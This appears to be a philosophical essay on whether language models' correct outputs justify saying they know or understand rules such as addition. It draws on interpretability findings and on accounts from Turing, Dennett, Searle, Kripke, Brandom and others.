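Beckmann and Queloz also separate *crystallised* understanding, which training has fixed in the weights, from *fluid* understanding, which a model would show by finding a new principle while it is running. This matches the difference between a general ability to continue series and a grasp of the particular rule in a prompt. The evidence from modular addition concerns only the crystallised kind. They say the fluid kind is usually harder for models, citing grid puzzles, although the best models had become much better at those by 2026.

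They describe a large model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from memorised passages to general circuits, that run in parallel with little central control. They cite research on syllogisms in which a circuit that responds to logical form competes with others that respond to content. The model is less likely to accept a valid argument with nonsensical premises, such as "all apples are vegetations" and "all vegetations are institutions", than one with sensible premises. It has a mechanism for the logical rule, but other mechanisms can outweigh it.

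Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad success in behaviour can't reveal whether a model relies on a unifying principle or many heuristics. Such success can't prove which one the model uses, but it can be evidence. Heuristics fail on particular kinds of problems, such as arguments with absurd premises or sums with long chains of carries, so success on those problems counts in favour of a principle.

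### What a mechanism leaves open

Evidence from inside a model isn't wholly independent of its outputs. Nikankin and colleagues searched for the arithmetic circuit using only prompts that the model had completed correctly, and they judged each component by its effect on the answer. This is a sensible way to find what produces correct answers, but it would find a circuit whether the model had a general method or many separate tricks. Determining which it has requires examining what the components do, because the circuit's existence can't by itself show this.

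Modular addition is a better case because the formula in the weights predicts the network's answers. Someone who had never seen those answers could work out from the formula that the network will give 13 for 55 + 71, and could then check a sum that nobody had tried. She would still need to know what addition is to recognise that the formula performs it.

The formula also accounts for only about 95% of the variation in the scores that the network gives to possible answers. When Nanda and colleagues used the formula's scores instead of the network's own, the error on new sums fell to about a fifth of its already tiny value. The weights produce the remaining 5% of the variation just as they produce the rest. We call it noise, and say that the network adds slightly imperfectly, because we have already taken addition as the standard. Kripke made the same point about a machine with a worn gear.

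The mixed mechanisms in larger models are hard to classify as either a rule or a table. The neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 applies to about 26,000 subtractions of numbers up to 1,000, most of which may never have appeared in the model's training data. A table would need a separate entry for each. But no neuron of this kind contains a rule for every subtraction.

Rough methods can also combine into an exact one. Different numbers that end in the same digit are at least ten apart, so an estimate within four of the total and the correct last digit together determine the total. If Claude's estimates for two-digit sums are always that close, its two calculations together conform to the rule of addition throughout that range. For 20-digit numbers, the estimate would still have to be within four of a total of about 10^20, and producing it would be nearly the whole task of adding.

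## Whether outputs alone justify saying that a model knows or understands

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough total with an exact last digit. Two people can agree about this and still disagree about whether the model understands addition, because they have different ideas of what understanding is. As Chen and colleagues point out, a test score could constitute understanding only if understanding is an ability. On other accounts, the score is at best evidence of understanding, and the strength of that evidence depends on the account.

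### Understanding as an ability

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered by imagining an oral exam for a machine whose sonnet begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine says it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests a winter's day, which would scan, and the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing noted that examiners already use such questions to find out whether a candidate really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

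*Deflating Deflationism* quotes Stevan Harnad, who reads Turing's test as a point about fairness. If we had written to a pen-pal all our lives, we would credit him with a mind without ever seeing him, so it would be arbitrary to deny one to a machine that wrote the same letters. On this reading, the letters are evidence of a mind, and Turing did not define understanding as doing well on the test.

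*Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (2024), by Kristian Gonzalez Barman, Sascha Caron, Tom Claassen and Henk de Regt, treats understanding as an ability to perform certain tasks. It grades understanding by whether someone can retrieve information, arrange it into an explanation, and infer how things would have been different in other circumstances. LOOK-UP, the table of observed falls, gives the distance a stone falls in two seconds. It can't explain why the stone falls four times as far in two seconds as in one, or give the distance it would fall on the Moon. EQUATION, which computes falls from a formula, can't do either of these things, since it accepts only a number of seconds. Someone could change its value for gravity from 9.8 to 1.6 and get 3.2 metres for two seconds on the Moon, but that person would be doing the part that shows understanding.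 By this standard, a language model that handled all three kinds of question would understand falling objects better than EQUATION does.

If an ability account is true, success across the whole range of cases is enough to show understanding. But observers see only some of the cases, and they also have to decide which ability those cases show. Chen and colleagues ask whether good predictions for a vacuum would show that EQUATION understands falling objects in general or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. Further tests can narrow the possibilities.

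### Predicting a system by its beliefs

Someone playing against a chess computer can predict that it will save its queen by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, even though she can't work out the move from its circuits. Daniel Dennett calls this taking the *intentional stance*. In "True Believers" (1981), he argues that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and widely has beliefs, and that there is nothing more to having them. Views of this kind are called interpretationist.

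Unlike an ability account, interpretationism doesn't require success. Wittgenstein's pupil, who writes 1004 after 1000, is easy to predict once we see how he takes the order, so he has a definite, though mistaken, belief about it. A model that continued with 1002 on one attempt and 1010 on the next would be much harder to interpret. Outputs could therefore establish a great deal if they were varied and stable, and errors would count as evidence as well as successes.

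Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, which on most theories require both internal representations and dispositions to act. They think the evidence for representations is strong. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves, and a model trained without any games that began with one of them did equally well on those games. They are less sure about dispositions to act, which would require a model's outputs to be stable enough that goals best explain them. A model's behaviour in games suggests that it has plans, but Goldstein and Levinstein consider the data inconclusive.

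Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, draw a much bolder conclusion from much simpler evidence, arguing that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent. They start from the observation that when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and says Paris. They then argue that whatever reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and that whatever knows things believes them. Answering is also an action, and they hold that actions come from intentions, which bring goals.

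Cappelen and Dever offer outputs as evidence that a model knows or understands, but they reject the view that having a mind is only a matter of behaving the right way. Similarly, if we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we conclude that he is the murderer, even though an innocent man could have stood there.

The first step of Cappelen and Dever's argument, that ChatGPT answers questions, is the hardest to accept. "It answered the question" can mean that the right words came out, or that it understood the question and replied to it. Anyone can see that the first is true of ChatGPT, but the rest of the argument depends on the second. Cappelen and Dever expect this objection and reply that people can observe that a model has answered them, just as they can with a friend. They defend this by pointing to people's skill at recognising minds.

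### Understanding as internal structure

On the view that understanding is a kind of internal organisation, outputs are only evidence of understanding. Ned Block holds a view of this kind about intelligence, and Beckmann and Queloz hold one about understanding. The evidence can still be strong. For example, correct answers to sums from a huge range rule out a lookup table containing every answer. But outputs can't distinguish between two structures that would give the same answers to every question.

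Structure can't be enough either. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who often misapplies it. Most of us would hesitate to say that he understands the law. The structure also has to help produce the right behaviour, so an account of understanding based on structure has to include behaviour too. Dr Decode, who ranks EQUATION above LOOK-UP, would presumably change his mind if EQUATION contained the formula but never used it.

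Cappelen and Dever doubt that looking inside a model can reveal what it is thinking. Researchers who find that a neuron responds most strongly to a picture resembling a dog's snout may conclude that the model recognises dogs partly by their snouts, but the picture is only an arrangement of pixels, and the researchers supplied the label. If the neurons that fired whenever you thought about Aristotle formed the shape of Argentina, it wouldn't follow that you were thinking about Argentina. This is a good objection to labels that researchers choose by appearance, but it applies less to the network that learned modular addition, because the formula in that network's weights predicts its answers.

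### Answering for one's moves

Kripke responds to his sceptic by asking when people are entitled to say that someone means addition by "plus", instead of looking for a fact that makes it true. They may say that Jones means addition if his answers agree with theirs often enough. Saying so is useful because people rely on such agreement, as when a customer asks a grocer for five apples and expects him to count as she does.

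On this view, outputs could provide nearly all the justification for saying that a model understands a rule. The community accepts Jones because of his responses, which are all it has to go by. A model that answers 125 to 68 + 57 and keeps agreeing with us would seem to qualify too, unless membership in the community requires more than agreement.

Other philosophers think that knowing or understanding something takes more than correct outputs. In "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956), Wilfrid Sellars argued that to call someone's state knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say. Robert Brandom compares a person who reports that something is red with a parrot that has learned to squawk "red" at red things. Unlike the parrot, the person knows that the thing is coloured and isn't green, and other people can ask her for her reasons.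 When she asserts something, she takes on a commitment, and her listeners keep score of her commitments and of what she is entitled to say.

*Asymmetric Communication* applies Brandom's idea to language models and finds that people do all the scorekeeping. The user decides whether an output is correct, people bear the consequences of acting on it, and an output that nobody takes up has no standing. This is easier to forget when a model is more capable, but it is still true. According to the paper, no behavioural evidence could show that a system takes part in the practice, because taking part means occupying a position, not having a capacity. Similarly, driving well doesn't show that someone has a driving licence.

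But someone without a licence can drive very well. If understanding a rule is like being able to drive, the paper has explained who answers for a model's outputs but left open whether the model understands anything. A defender could reply that whether a car stays on the road doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, whereas only a practice makes 1002 right and 1004 wrong. That may be true, but a practice can also set the standard for those who take no part in it. People made the rules of chess, and a chess program's moves are legal or illegal by those rules, although the program took no part in making them.

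A model may also accept correction and give reasons. In an example from Cappelen and Dever, ChatGPT says that John McDowell wrote *The Varieties of Reference*. When the user tells it that Gareth Evans did, it admits the mistake and thanks her. *Asymmetric Communication* holds that the output was wrong but the mistake wasn't the model's, because the model hadn't committed itself to anything.

The user could test this further by insisting, falsely, that Peter Strawson wrote the book. If the model apologises again, it is probably responding to her insistence rather than to reasons. If it refuses and explains why, it is doing something closer to what Brandom describes, and outputs can show this difference. Still, the model may name McDowell again to the next user unless someone changes its weights or gives it the correction. Nobody can hold the model to what it wrote, either. In 2024, a Canadian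 tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, although the airline had suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Yet people don't seem to need lasting correction or liability to understand something. A man with severe amnesia forgets by the evening that anyone corrected him, and a small child isn't liable for what she says, but both may understand "add two". Adults ask a child for reasons long before she can give good ones, and she learns to give them partly because they ask.

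The paper leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems a place in the practice. If a law did so without changing the systems themselves, it would be strange for a model to begin understanding addition on the day the law came into force. This suggests this version of the account is better as a theory of responsibility than of understanding.

### Conscious understanding and the Chinese room

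In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), John Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man matches the shapes of the characters against the rules and passes out other characters, which are excellent answers. The people outside think that someone in the room understands Chinese, but the man doesn't. A common reply is that he is only one part of the system, and the whole system understands. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

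Searle stipulates that the outputs are perfect, so if he is right, no outputs could show that a model understands. Cappelen and Dever reply, as they do about Jones, that the room shows the evidence could mislead us, which we already knew. A sceptic has to name the feature that the room lacks and show that language models lack it too. Searle's candidate is the causal powers of the brain. Another is conscious experience, and Chen and colleagues suggest that people side with Searle partly because the man's experience differs from a Chinese speaker's.

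The Chinese room example is less persuasive for arithmetic. Suppose the slips of paper contain sums in unfamiliar numerals, and the rulebook explains how to add in columns. After an hour the man might realise that he is adding. He could shuffle Chinese characters indefinitely without learning that one of them means "hamburger", but he could work out what the numerals mean from the pattern in the sums. However, his answers were already correct before he realised he was adding, so nobody could tell from them that something had changed.

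In *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* (2017), the philosopher David Bourget argues that grasping a proposition is a matter of conscious experience rather than of drawing the right inferences. He says that a person who has never seen colours can believe that ripe tomatoes are red without grasping it. In a similar example from Chen and colleagues, someone who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth may understand this much better after seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn.

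It isn't obvious what experience would go with grasping "+2". It might be the feeling people express by saying "Now I can go on", but people sometimes have this feeling and then go on wrongly, and someone who understands the rule still understands it while she is asleep and doesn't have the feeling. Someone who thinks understanding requires experience could reply that it requires only the ability to have the experience. A model's correct series would then show that the model understood the rule only if it also showed that the model was conscious, and writing 1002 and 1004 doesn't seem to be evidence either way.

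Lisa Miracchi Titus objects, without appealing to experience, to the idea that models understand language. In *Does ChatGPT Have Semantic Understanding?* (2024), she argues that a system understands words only if their meanings help to explain what it does with them. ChatGPT uses statistics about which words occur together, and she thinks these can explain its behaviour without appealing to meanings. This is a serious challenge for a word like "strawberry" but less so for "six", because much of the meaning of "six" is its place between "five" and "seven" and its role in sums. A network that has extracted those relations from text may have learned most of the word's meaning.

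Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make a related point with a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. Because it has never seen anything on land, they think it would not understand an islander's description of a catapult. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about what the octopus can represent, but they note that it could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, much as scientists do about things too small to see. If the messages contained the islanders' accounts, the octopus would need fewer hypotheses, because it would already have all the numbers.

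### The two systems under each account

Chen and colleagues compare LOOK-UP and EQUATION by ability, internal structure, experience and history. Under a historical requirement, a system's model or ability must have the right causes. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient, Alex, from their sessions. We may want to say that it understands Alex but not a similar woman it has never met, even if sessions with her would have left it in the same state. The table also gives verdicts for interpretationist and practice accounts.

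| Account | Does LOOK-UP understand falls? | Does EQUATION? | What correct outputs could establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Only for times in its table | Yes, where air resistance is slight | Understanding itself, if success covered the whole range |
| Interpretationist | Hardly, since its table predicts it better than any belief would | Perhaps in a minimal way | A great deal, if they were varied and stable |
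| Internal structure | No | Yes, because it represents how distance depends on time | Evidence of the structure |
| History | Perhaps something narrow, since its entries record real falls | It depends on where the formula came from | Indirect evidence of the history |
| Practice | No | No | Nearly enough for Kripke, nothing for *Asymmetric Communication* |
| Experience | Only if it is conscious | Only if it is conscious | As much as they show about consciousness |

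LOOK-UP's higher test score helps it only on an ability account, and even there only if we ignore times that aren't in its table.

### Why a few answers are enough for people

A law graduate who passes the bar exam is allowed to practise, even though she has answered only a tiny share of the questions that clients will bring her. Chen and colleagues explain that her score is a sign of other things, such as what she has learned and can do. GPT-4 also did well in the exam, but it has no experience of legal work and may lack the ability to generalise that the exam measures in people.

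The difference depends on how often people and models would pass without understanding. Suppose, using invented numbers, that nine in ten people who understand the law pass, along with one in twenty of those who don't. A pass then multiplies the odds that a person understands by 18. A model may have been trained on thousands of old questions with their answers, so suppose it has a three in five chance of passing without understanding, and still nine in ten with it. A pass then multiplies the odds by only 1.5, though it would be stronger evidence for a model trained on less legal text. We also start with more confidence in people because their misunderstandings are familiar to us, as the argument about potemkin understanding assumes.

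People recognise understanding by signs such as clear explanations, apt examples and admissions of error. Human text is full of these signs, and training on it makes a model likely to produce them where a person would. They are therefore the outputs most likely to appear without the understanding that usually causes them.

Cappelen and Dever think that people are too good at detecting minds for this to be a serious worry. They put our success rate well above 99%, since hardly anyone mistakes a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for a machine. Many people who talk to language models judge that the models say and believe things, and Cappelen and Dever count these judgements as strong evidence that they do. But people achieved that success rate when nearly everything that talked fluently was a person, so it doesn't show that they can recognise a fluent talker that has no mind.

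They consider the possibility that we are good at detecting people and infer minds only from that. They answer that readers readily attribute thoughts to fictional creatures with very strange bodies. In fiction, though, the author has usually told us that the creature thinks. Their discussion of ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot with canned replies, is more persuasive. A company vice-president once took it for a person, but after four replies he was complaining that the exchange was ridiculous. Conversations with current models hold up for far longer. This rules out a trick as simple as ELIZA's, but the models could still show signs of understanding without understanding.

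### Does training explain the answers away?

A debunking argument attributes outputs that look like understanding to some other cause. *Deflating Deflationism* examines two such arguments. One is based on models' failures on slightly altered questions. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon who is about to operate on his son says "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have given the same answer to versions in which the mother dies in the crash or the surgeon is a man.

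The paper compares this with a mistake people make. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say two, although they know that the Ark was Noah's. They still know the story, but the familiar question triggers a familiar answer. This is a fair reply to a single failure, but a weaker one to a pattern of failures, such as a sudden collapse in accuracy on sums just longer than those in the training data, because the learned answer to some other question can't explain that pattern.

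The second version appeals to how models work or how they came about. A critic says that a model only predicts the next token, so there is no need to suppose that it reasons. *Deflating Deflationism* replies that this argument succeeds only if the two explanations compete and the critic's is better, but often they don't compete. To predict what follows "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model has to complete a logical argument, and it might get good at this by learning to reason. The critic's explanation is also uninformative because it fits every possible output, whereas the claim that the model can reason at least predicts further successes.

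These replies work well against slogans about prediction, but not against a specific rival explanation, such as a store of answers or a shortcut for carrying. An explanation like that competes with the claim that the model has a general rule, and it predicts where the model will fail. The paper accepts something close to this when it attributes the prediction of fragile performance to the hypothesis of superficial pattern matching, not to the bare fact that models predict tokens. So anyone who wants to debunk a model's arithmetic has to propose a specific rival explanation and test it, not just describe the model's training.

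A model's training casts much more doubt on what it writes about its own understanding than on what it gets right. *Deflating Deflationism* concedes that models can describe experiences because their training text contains so many such descriptions, and that this explanation competes with the claim that models have experiences. The same seems true of "I understand" and "Now I see the pattern". A network can learn from human text to write these phrases at suitable moments, whether or not it has understood anything. But text full of sums can't teach a network to add new pairs of numbers correctly unless the network acquires some method that gives the right totals.

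### Knowing that, knowing how and understanding

Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing *that* something is so from knowing *how* to do something. A pupil may know that 1002 follows 1000 in the "+2" series, and he may also know how to continue the series. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in "Knowing How" (2001) that knowing *how* is a kind of knowing *that*, because knowing how to do something is knowing that a particular method is a way to do it. Even if they are right, different outputs support the claim that the pupil knows 1002 follows 1000 and the claim that he knows how to continue the series.

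Reliable correct answers are good evidence that a model knows particular facts, even if it memorised them. Cappelen and Dever imagine a critic, Adam, who accepts that Claude correctly named Madrid as the capital of Spain but denies that it knew. They say that this makes the correct answer an unexplained fluke. Adam could explain it by a stored link between "Spain" and "Madrid", but most people have roughly the same thing, and we say that they know the capital. An encyclopedia also stores the fact but doesn't know it, presumably because it can't do anything with it. Using the fact, say to plan a journey, is therefore better evidence of knowledge than repeating it.

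The evidence needed to say that a model knows something depends on what one thinks knowledge requires. *Deflating Deflationism* defends an undemanding standard, on which a belief is an internal state with a certain content and the right causes and effects, and needn't involve any experience. A model could meet this standard. Someone who agrees with Sellars that a knower must be able to justify what she says will also want the model to give reasons that hold up when challenged.

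To justify saying that a model knows how to do something, we need a run of successes on varied cases, and the claim should extend no further than those cases make likely. Outputs can strongly support the claim that a model knows how to add numbers of up to ten digits. This claim can be true even if the model adds with a patchwork of shortcuts, because people who know how to do something may do it in quite different ways. The same outputs give less support to the stronger claim that the model knows the rule of addition.

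Understanding requires something else. Many philosophers describe it as seeing how things are connected, and James Woodward, whom Chen and colleagues cite, explains this as being able to say what would have happened if things had been different. A pupil may know that you divide by a fraction by turning it upside down and multiplying, and know how to do it, without understanding why it works. Giving him more divisions to do won't show whether he understands, but asking him why the method works might, provided he hasn't memorised the explanation.

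A model is unlikely to have memorised answers about an invented rule. A user could tell a model to add 2 each time, but 4 after a number ending in 6, and then ask whether the series from 0 will ever reach a number ending in 8. It won't, because it goes from each number ending in 6 to the next one ending in 0. She could also ask which final digit would be missing if the exception applied after numbers ending in 4 instead. The answer is 6. Correct answers to a dozen questions like these would be good evidence that the model had grasped how the rule works, at least for the length of that conversation. Continuing the series correctly would be weaker evidence, since a model could write 20 after 16 by applying the instruction one step at a time, without working out that the series skips every number ending in 8.
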